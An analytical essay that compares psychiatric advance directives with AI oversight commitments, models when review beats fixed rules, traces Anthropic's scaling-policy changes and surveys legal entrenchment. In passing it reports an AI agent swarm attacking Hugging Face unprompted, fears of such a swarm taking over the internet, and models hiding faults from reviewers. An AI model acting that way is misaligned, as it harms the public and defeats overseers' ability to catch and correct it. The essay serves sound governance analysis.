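Under a capacity requirement, when a patient who seems incapacitated says she is cancelling her directive, clinicians must decide whether they may treat her and whether the treatment would count as voluntary. Srebnik and Kim found that only Washington's statute answered these questions. It allowed the directive to serve as voluntary consent if treatment did not require physical force or restraint. In other states, they expected clinicians to enforce a directive against a protesting patient only if a court had found her incompetent or she met the criteria for involuntary commitment. Clinicians would then have other legal grounds for treating her and would need the directive less.

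The test may also miss incapacity caused by mania. Under Washington's definition, a person is incapacitated if she cannot understand the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, or cannot communicate her decision. It does not mention appreciation, the ability that mania mainly damages. Gergel and Owen consider Washington's cognitive definition of capacity a poor fit for mania, and Helen could probably have passed such a test on the day she leased her second shop.

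Many patients want to keep the power to revoke. Of the 106 people in Srebnik and Kim's study who wrote directives, only 57% did not want to be able to cancel them while incapacitated. Srebnik and Kim do not report the participants' reasons. They ask whether people who want a revocable directive would write any directive in a state that offered only irrevocable ones, and whether those who did would feel coerced. They recommend letting patients choose whether their directives are revocable, at least until researchers know more about how clinicians treat people who try to revoke.

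Few patients may ever face this choice. Across the participants' 487 crises, nobody revoked a whole directive. In 105 crises (22%), they changed their minds about a particular instruction, most often about whether to go to hospital. Srebnik and Kim conclude that concerns about revocation may be overblown. But clinicians may rarely have relied on the directives, leaving patients little reason to cancel them. Helen also wants to guard against the most common change of mind in the study, the one about going to hospital.

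### Competence as a matter of degree

These rules treat capacity as something a person either has or lacks. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that it comes in degrees. They focus on "spiralling", the period when a patient's symptoms have begun to return but she has not yet relapsed. Prompt treatment might still prevent the relapse, but many patients at this stage can pass a capacity test and are legally free to refuse it.

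Standing and Lawlor begin their argument with ordinary language. People can be more or less competent at playing the guitar, and any threshold for competence to make decisions must also be a point on some scale. A patient may be above the threshold both when she writes her directive and when she rejects it, yet be much less competent the second time. Standing and Lawlor suggest that clinicians could compare her competence on the two occasions, or raise the threshold for cancelling a directive. With a higher threshold, a patient competent enough to make an ordinary refusal might not be competent enough to overturn a carefully considered plan.

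The regulator could make this comparison with test scores. Suppose reviewers must find 65% of planted errors to pass. The staff who wrote the rule found 88%, and their successors find 70%. If passing is the only requirement, the successors may repeal the rule. On Standing and Lawlor's view, passing does not by itself entitle them to repeal it, because the people who made the rule were better at judging evidence.

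But the successors have more evidence to judge by. Helen's directive draws on three earlier episodes, so a fourth is unlikely to teach her much that she did not know when she wrote it. A rule written in 2026, however, relies mostly on forecasts. A less skilled reviewer in 2031 will have seen how the AI systems behaved in the meantime, and may be better able to decide.

Standing and Lawlor would let a patient change or cancel her contract once she is stable. They compare the clinician to a passer-by who stops a stranger from walking onto a damaged bridge, and who may hold him back until it is clear whether he knows about the damage. They also suggest how to recognise a genuine change of mind. Jack, their imaginary patient, might make an appointment to cancel his contract and explain his reasons, or he might first object after the police have arrested him and a psychiatrist wants to medicate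 him. In the second case, they suggest that clinicians ask whether he has rationally reconsidered his plan and why he did not cancel it earlier.

An agency could apply this idea by considering proposals to repeal the rule only when no company is waiting for a decision. This would make it harder for a minister to push through a repeal for the sake of one model. The restriction would be less useful against a lasting loss of skill. Jack can make his appointment while he is well, but an agency in permanent decline has no such period. Its staff could still judge badly after reconsidering the rule calmly and at length.

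Directives that take effect without a capacity test risk imposing treatment on someone who is well. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, so a healthy woman could have met the conditions by doing both in the week before Christmas.

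Gergel and Owen's model uses a person's known warning signs as evidence of lost capacity. One of P's signs is talking about philosophical questions, which wouldn't be a warning sign in most people. Clinicians who saw it in him would assess his capacity in light of his history. Kane (2017), in *Ulysses in the United Kingdom*, objects that a standard of capacity tailored to the individual either lacks a coherent foundation or leaves room for errors that lead to a double standard or unjustified enforcement. If two people reason equally well about the same drug but only one has a directive, she could lose the right to refuse it while the other keeps that right. If the clinicians have misread her signs, they will also be forcing treatment on someone who can decide for herself.

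Kane also objects that clinicians in Gergel and Owen's model judge the patient partly by how she thinks and behaves at other times. Kane argues that this turns the test of capacity into something like a test of authenticity (whether the decision is truly the patient's own) and fails to allow for differences in prognosis between patients.

Gergel and Owen partly answer the worry about errors. They report that assessors agree very well with one another when they use a structured method in settings where mania is common. This is weaker evidence about the early stage of an episode, when Helen wants to be assessed. According to Gergel and colleagues, the main concern about self-binding directives is whether assessors can be certain of incapacity at that stage.

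Kane proposes instead to justify early treatment by the risk to the particular patient, which would be closer to existing mental health law. Helen's clinicians would ask what usually happens to her and the bakery after several nights without sleep. An outside body could similarly ask how much damage would follow if the regulator's staff were wrong to repeal the rule. This would spare it from having to prove that the staff were less competent than their predecessors, but estimating the harm that a badly supervised model could do also takes supervisory capacity.

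### When review is better than a fixed rule

Most of these proposals rely on someone to review requests to revoke a commitment. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how good the reviewer must be for the review to be worthwhile.

Suppose that a share *q* of requests are right, because the commitment has become harmful or pointless. Refusing a right request costs *B*, the cost of wrongly staying bound. Granting a wrong request costs *R*, the cost of wrongly releasing someone. The reviewer approves right requests at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *f*. The average cost per request is then:

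- *qB* if nobody can revoke
- (1 − *q*)*R* if anyone can revoke
- *q*(1 − *s*)*B* + (1 − *q*)*fR* with a review

Comparing the first and last of these costs shows that a review is better than refusing every request only if

*s*/*f* > (1 − *q*)*R* / (*qB*)

The left side measures how well the reviewer tells right requests from wrong ones. The right side rises when wrong requests are more common or more dangerous.

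In the table, a strong reviewer approves 90% of right requests and 10% of wrong ones, while a weak reviewer approves 60% of right requests and 40% of wrong ones. The first commitment resembles an oversight rule that successors mostly want to drop for bad reasons, with serious consequences if they succeed. The second resembles an outdated rule that most people are right to challenge.

| | Refuse all requests | Grant all requests | Strong review | Weak review |
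|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.3, *B* = 1, *R* = 2 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| *q* = 0.8, *B* = 1, *R* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For the first commitment, review does better than refusing every request only if the ratio *s*/*f* is above about 4.7. With the strong reviewer, whose ratio is 9, losses are much smaller than under refusal, but with the weak reviewer, whose ratio is 1.5, they are more than twice as large. An agency that kept its review procedure after its reviewers' ability had declined would therefore do worse than one that had never allowed revocation.

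For the second commitment, weak review is better than refusing every request to revoke, but it causes twice the loss of letting anyone revoke, because the weak reviewer blocks many requests that should succeed. A decline in the reviewer's ability can therefore be a reason to let people revoke freely rather than a reason to hold firm.

As the ability to supervise declines, reviewing each request loses its advantage over a fixed rule of granting or refusing them all. If a reviewer approves right and wrong requests at the same rate, the expected loss from review is a weighted average of the losses from the two fixed rules, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them. Review can stop being worthwhile well before that point. A reviewer who judges 75% of each kind of request correctly has an expected loss of 0.425 in the first case, which is already worse than refusing everything, and 0.25 in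 the second, which is worse than granting everything.

The people who write the commitment should therefore choose the fallback while they can still judge which kind of mistake would do more harm. They might send requests to a panel as long as its members pass the test with planted errors, and keep the rule in place if the members fail. The share of right requests, *q*, will probably rise as the technology moves away from what the rule was written for, so a rule that should stay in force for three years should perhaps lapse after ten.

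A reviewer's approval rate is weak evidence about *s* and *f*. Appelbaum reports that in states where a court must find a patient incompetent before staff can medicate her against her will, courts typically authorise treatment in more than 90% of the cases they decide. These courts may be good reviewers who see mostly strong cases, or they may approve almost anything. Appelbaum says experienced observers sense that courts find a way to justify treatment when it seems clearly needed, sometimes despite the legal criteria. An agency could learn more about its panel by sending it invented requests, some sound and some with planted flaws, and counting how many of each it approved.

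### Waiting periods, second keys and escape clauses

A waiting period can sort requests without anyone having to judge them, if people with bad reasons give up sooner than people with good ones. Suppose that, for the first commitment, 90% of right requests and 15% of wrong ones survive a six-month wait. Granting the surviving requests then gives an average loss of 0.24, compared with 0.30 for refusing every request, though this leaves out any harm done during the wait. A wait suits mania, because Helen will probably regain capacity within weeks. It may also outlast a minister's enthusiasm for a particular investment. But it doesn't help with successors who have permanently lost their skill, because they will still be sincerely mistaken after six months.

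A second key requires another person to agree before anyone can lift the commitment. Two weak reviewers who judge independently would both approve 36% of right requests and 16% of wrong ones. For the first commitment, this reduces the expected loss from 0.68 to about 0.42, which is still worse than refusing every request. Four weak reviewers reduce it to 0.297, slightly better than refusing every request, but they approve only about 13% of right requests. If all four rely on the same AI summary and reach the same answer, the extra keys add no protection. A second key is most useful when its holder still has the ability that the others have lost.

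An *escape clause* is a term that says when people may set a commitment aside. Economists have studied such clauses in monetary policy, where a government wants to promise low inflation but may need to respond to a crisis. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keep the power to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. Dismissal would be worth that loss only in an extreme crisis, so in such a crisis the banker gives way to keep the job.

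The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding an institution comes from its audience, the people who would punish the government for doing so. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or do not bother anyone enough to object. An AI regulator's audience may be weak. If the public cannot tell whether a model was safe to release, it may not punish an agency that waived its own rule to allow the release.

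A penalty for revoking a commitment also works better against temptation than against a lost ability to supervise. An official who knows her reasons are weak will not accept a large penalty to act on them, but one who sincerely trusts a mistaken summary may accept almost any penalty. If the penalty is very large, the agency may never make the commitment. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify what policymakers lose by going back on a promise as a key reason why they avoid strong commitments.

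*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a commitment that needs neither a reviewer nor a list of emergencies. In its model, a person expects to be tempted to spend too much, but also expects to learn more about her needs. She must decide in advance which spending choices to rule out. Ruling out more choices protects her from temptation but leaves her less able to respond to what she learns. The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and under certain conditions that minimum is all she needs. She can save more than the minimum without justifying her choice to anyone. Amador and colleagues suggest that the analysis may also help with regulations such as minimum schooling laws.

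Halac and Yared take a similar approach to governments that tend to overspend. They note that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. An oversight rule is limited in the same way because nobody in 2026 can list every circumstance in which a regulator might need to depart from it.

For the regulator, the equivalent of minimum savings might be a rule that staff must repeat at least 5% of the tests with their own tools, whatever the AI summary shows. Her successors could repeat more tests or change the tools, but could not go below 5%. The savings model depends on the person still being able to interpret what she learns about her needs, so it fits weakness of will better than lost ability. Successors who could no longer judge the evidence might choose the 5% of tests least likely to reveal a problem. The rule could prevent this by requiring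 them to draw the sample at random.

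## How AI companies' commitments to pause were made and withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pause the development and release of AI models if its safeguards did not keep up with their abilities. The policy included thresholds, an escape clause and a procedure for changing it. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026. No outsider had to agree to the change, and Anthropic did not claim to have become worse at judging AI.

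### The commitment of 2023

Anthropic built the policy on if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). In its announcement of the 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about what future models would require.

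The threat of a pause gave these rules their force, because a company that has to stop work when its safeguards are late has a strong reason to start on them early. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would help with the higher levels once they saw the danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Governments moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, though California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

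### How the exceptions grew

The first version contained a narrow escape clause. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, of October 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

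The 2024 clause was much easier to trigger because it required only one careless competitor, rather than the reckless actor and looming catastrophe required in 2023. An industry with several closely matched companies is likely to contain such a competitor. If the imaginary agency's staff could stop repeating tests by hand whenever another country's regulator approved models without doing so, the rule would look strict but might never delay a release. Williams and Freund conclude that the escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

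Anthropic loosened smaller parts of the policy too. Anthropic records these changes, and its reasons for them, in the policy's change log.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would now prompt more testing, and no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first considered, this ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
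| October 2024 | It extended one of the deadlines for a full assessment from three months to six | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | It no longer had to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats came by other routes |

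The reasons are plausible, and Anthropic also added thresholds in the same period, including one for models that speed up AI research. But it relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. An outsider watching only for a repeal of the pause would have missed all four changes.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved its most demanding safety standards into the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

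Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, it also blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company would struggle to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

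Several commitments remained unconditional:

- Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.
- It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them, although the goals are "not hard commitments".
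- It will commission a review by an outside party about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures.

Anthropic also commits to delaying its work in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. But it doesn't commit to any delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

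Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. In that case, the old policy would have kept the stronger requirements in place, whereas the new one leaves them as recommendations.

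In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. By July its policy was that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, a promise it could keep even if it decided not to pause.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic had not bound itself irrevocably, because it could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. The 2023 text supports him only in part, because its escape clause covered an extreme emergency and did not mention ordinary competition.

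Karnofsky's broadest argument is that a binding rule can commit a company to the wrong thing. A rule helps only if the people who write it predict the future well enough, and he now thinks this is harder than he once believed. His example is information security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. He also fears that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

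Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would pass the higher thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required Anthropic to protect them against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He believes that some companies close behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity, and that it might not have alarmed governments, because there is a long period in which a company can't prove whether its models are safe or dangerous. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

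Karnofsky also disputes that a voluntary pause was ever a core aim of the policy. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies, which were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks the policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable goal. For example, Anthropic's defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, needed cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities. A public goal backed by the company's leaders got them to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can supply much of the pressure that the threat of a pause used to provide.

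Anthropic could have kept the commitment until it needed to drop it. Karnofsky thinks this would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one for achievable improvements and one for reducing risk to a very low level. He also feared that dropping it at the last minute would teach other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Some people ask why anyone should make a commitment that they can revise at any time. Karnofsky replies that revising this one was slow and laborious. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

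The argument that a commitment can bind a company to the wrong thing works well against detailed lists of security measures. It is less persuasive against the commitment to pause, which left Anthropic free to choose how to reduce the risk. Karnofsky argues against that commitment mainly by predicting how competitors and governments would react. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he does not think he can define them precisely enough for a commitment. He may be right about that, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a document they cannot read.

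### The complaint about a broken promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's commitment to pause as a binding promise. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it, and some people now have less confidence in its new commitments. Others argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest.

People may have acted on that impression. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not say that the pause commitment was one of these practices, but very likely at least one person took a job partly because of it. Legislators might also have seen less need for a law if the leading companies had already promised to pause.

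The comparison with a patient fails here because Helen wrote her directive mainly to protect herself, while Anthropic made its commitment to protect other people. Helen can cancel her directive when she is well without wronging anyone. But someone who makes a promise for another person's benefit usually needs that person's consent, or at least a very good excuse, to be released from it. On this view, being of sound mind made Anthropic able to reconsider, but did not necessarily give it the right to release itself.

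Williams and Freund share some of these worries but are ambivalent. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have drawn public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they consider the collective problem real.

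They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return, which they prefer. They value the risk reports and the roadmap, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked it to promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to require the board's approval before releasing very capable models.

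Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, because legislators are better off knowing this than relying on a promise that will fail when they need it. But all three courses leave Anthropic in control of its own commitment. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is collective, the company should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and that its efforts to do so seemed to fall short.

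They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency. The AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that four companies had weakened or dropped such commitments. This fits their prediction, but those companies faced the same competitive pressure as Anthropic and might have done so without its example.

### A competent change of mind

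Anthropic changed its commitment much as Jack, in Standing and Lawlor's example, makes an appointment to cancel his contract. It debated the change for a year, published its reasons and acted before its models had reached the higher levels. Most American statutes on psychiatric directives would allow a patient in Jack's condition to revoke a directive.

Anthropic's leaders may have been responding to temptation even though they made the decision calmly. They could see that the commitment might soon become very expensive, and people who expect to be tempted can prepare an excuse in advance. Karnofsky's account makes this possibility hard to dismiss. He says that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the lack of political support for regulation was not recent news. The company had certainly learned that thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected, but outsiders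 cannot tell how much this influenced the decision compared with the expected expense.

Competition also makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's decision to weak will. The ropes protected Ulysses regardless of what other ships did, but a pause by one AI company may do little for public safety if its competitors carry on. A company with perfect self-control could therefore have made the same decision. It needed a way to bind its competitors too, and making its own promise stricter would not have done that.

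The history shows that an escape clause does little to restrain a company that can rewrite the whole policy. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had to point to a competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then press the US government to act. It avoided both steps by amending the policy. Under versions 3.0 and 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The rules do not require a waiting period or the consent of anyone outside the company.

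The case is weaker evidence about commitments meant for a time of declining judgement, because Anthropic's judgement was not in question. It doesn't show that such commitments must fail, least of all ones a court could enforce. But the procedure for changing a commitment doesn't test the judgement of the people who use it. If AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's risk analysis in 2029 and its staff could no longer find the mistakes, the board could still drop the safeguards against biological weapons by the same vote. It could also publish an explanation as fluent and reasonable as the one from February 2026, and readers would struggle to tell an informed revision from one based on a faulty analysis.

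The year of internal debate might not protect the company then either. The debate lasted that long partly because people at Anthropic cared about the old policy and understood it well enough to argue. Employees who relied on the same AI analysis might have nothing to object to. Fewer employees could also see the full evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to sharing complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly edited version for the rest, because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

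### Slowing down without a rule

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

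Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This change shows how quickly an expert's view of the danger can shift, and gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company should not fix the time for a pause years in advance. In its February policy revision, Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as an ability to keep under assessment. By September, a cyberattack by AI agents was one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down.

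Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one on its own. It would give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had, by Amodei's account, advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

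On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). No particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic's existing models remained available. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

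News reports differ on whether the pause covers training or release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay in training, although the headline refers to release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) adds that this pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for detecting harm. Outsiders could hold the company to a delay until January because they can check the date, but only Anthropic can say when its internal systems are good enough.

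The delay weakens the argument that a lone company cannot afford to slow down. Anthropic did not wait for its competitors, and Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption may explain the rise. The delay is also only six weeks, while Karnofsky thought the old policy might require years. He had predicted that such a policy would not make any leading company slow down significantly by itself. He may still be right, because no rule required this delay and Anthropic can end it at any time.

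Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait would give people some time to examine a model before it influences its successor, though two weeks may be too short to find a fault that the model can hide. Amodei still describes pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company that had lost its ability to judge AI might never reach that conclusion.

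### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest commitment is also the easiest to abandon. In September King Charles III met leading figures in AI at Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation then held further confidential discussions and published the results on 4 December (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to the ten principles.

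Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) concludes that the principles are not legally binding, since they are voluntary and carry no penalties. It suggests that critics could later quote the principles against the companies that "put their names to" them, but Faisal reports that there is no list of signatories. Without one, a company can ignore the principles without having to withdraw from them, and say that its employees only attended a discussion.

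The table compares the ways out of these commitments. The costs are estimates, because nobody has yet withdrawn from any of the later ones.

| Commitment | Who can withdraw it | How | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Its board, on a proposal from two executives | Approve and publish a new version | Loss of trust among staff and the public |
| Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic | End or narrow their access | Suspicion, and a weaker case for requiring access by law |
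| Delay of the next model | Anthropic | Start training | Low if it can point to some progress |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic | End the trial | Low, since it is only a trial |
| Dumfries House Principles | Each company for itself | Ignore them | Critics may quote them |

All these consequences depend on somebody noticing the withdrawal and caring about it. Giving evaluators access is the most promising arrangement, because evaluators inside the company could notice its safety work getting worse before its managers did. They would still need skills that had not declined in the same way, and permission to publish what they found. Even then, they could only warn the public, and Anthropic could respond by ending their access.

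## Legal ways to make an oversight rule hard to repeal

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had a say in the decision. A legislature can remove that freedom by turning such a promise into law. It can also stop a regulator's later managers from abandoning the tests that staff repeat by hand. But the legislature can later repeal its own laws. Thomas Hobbes described this problem in 1651 when he wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound" (quoted in *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson 2011).

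*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary rule. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) distinguishes hard entrenchment, which prevents a later majority from acting, from soft entrenchment, which only puts obstacles in its way. Almost all the legal methods available for protecting an oversight rule are soft entrenchment.

### From executive order to constitution

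Suppose a government wants to protect the rule that no company may release a model until human staff have repeated a sample of its safety tests. The table lists five legal ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Device | Who can undo it openly | How fast | Quieter routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, or the next one | A day | Let its deadlines pass |
| Ordinary statute | A later legislature | Days to years | Postpone it, redefine a term, stop enforcing it |
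| Regulator with its own mandate | A later legislature | As for a statute | Leave posts empty, cut the budget |
| Treaty with a notice period | Each government, for itself | Often months to a year | Choose an easy target, read the text narrowly |
| Constitutional rule | A supermajority, sometimes with states or voters | Weeks to decades | Declare an emergency, reinterpret the text |

An executive order is the weakest kind of rule because a president can revoke it without anyone's vote. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

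How hard a statute is to repeal depends on the country. A British government with a firm majority can repeal an act within days. In the United States, both chambers have to pass the repeal, the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto the bill. Old statutes can therefore survive without special protection. Vermeule recalls in *Superstatutes* that the English scholar H.W. Horwill counted the Electoral Count Act of 1887 as part of the American constitution in all but name. Congress rewrote that act in 2022 by passing another ordinary statute.

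*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) uses a law that bans bicycles from a park to show how a later legislature could get around a law without repealing it. The legislature could declare that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles", not bicycles. It could also tell the park police to concentrate on litter, give a tax cut to anyone fined for cycling, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". A government could get around an AI oversight rule in similar ways. It might classify a new model as an "update", which needs no review, or tell inspectors to concentrate on privacy complaints.

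Posner and Vermeule do not think such tricks make entrenchment pointless, because courts have to recognise evasion of every kind of law. This answer is weaker for an oversight rule, because someone must be able to tell that an "update" is really a new model, and that takes the supervisory capacity the agency expects to lose.

A regulator with its own mandate gives the rule a staff who will notice and object to attacks on it, but the government can still disable the regulator without repealing its statute. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide cases because seats were left empty, and nearly 3,800 appeals piled up. Levinson gives an older example from the courts. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist party tried to hold on to power through the judges it had appointed.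 Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the act that had reorganised the courts, began impeaching judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into docility.

A treaty with a notice period delays withdrawal and lets other countries see it coming. A country leaving the Paris climate agreement must give a year's notice. The United States has left twice, in November 2020 and January 2026, and after the first departure a new president brought it back within four months. A government can also weaken its commitment without leaving, because each country sets its own target. The place of treaties in the table is debatable, since American presidents have usually withdrawn from them without a vote in Congress. A treaty protects the testing rule better if a domestic statute contains the same rule, because leaving the treaty then does not end the duty at home.

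### Why one legislature usually cannot bind the next

A legislature can try to make a statute harder to repeal by adding a clause about its repeal, but that clause must also protect itself. Posner and Vermeule use the example of a ban on bicycles, with a second rule that requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority could repeal the second rule by a simple vote and then repeal the ban. A third rule protecting the second would itself need protection, and so on without end. Posner and Vermeule solve this with a single clause that requires two-thirds to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. Entrenchment is therefore logically possible, but a legal system need not accept it.

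Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 generally required two-thirds of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In autumn 2019, Boris Johnson's government failed three times to reach that number. The day after the third defeat, the Commons passed a one-off bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

American courts have ruled similarly. Ohio's legislature once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. A later legislature moved the seat, and in 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the earlier legislature could not prevent this.

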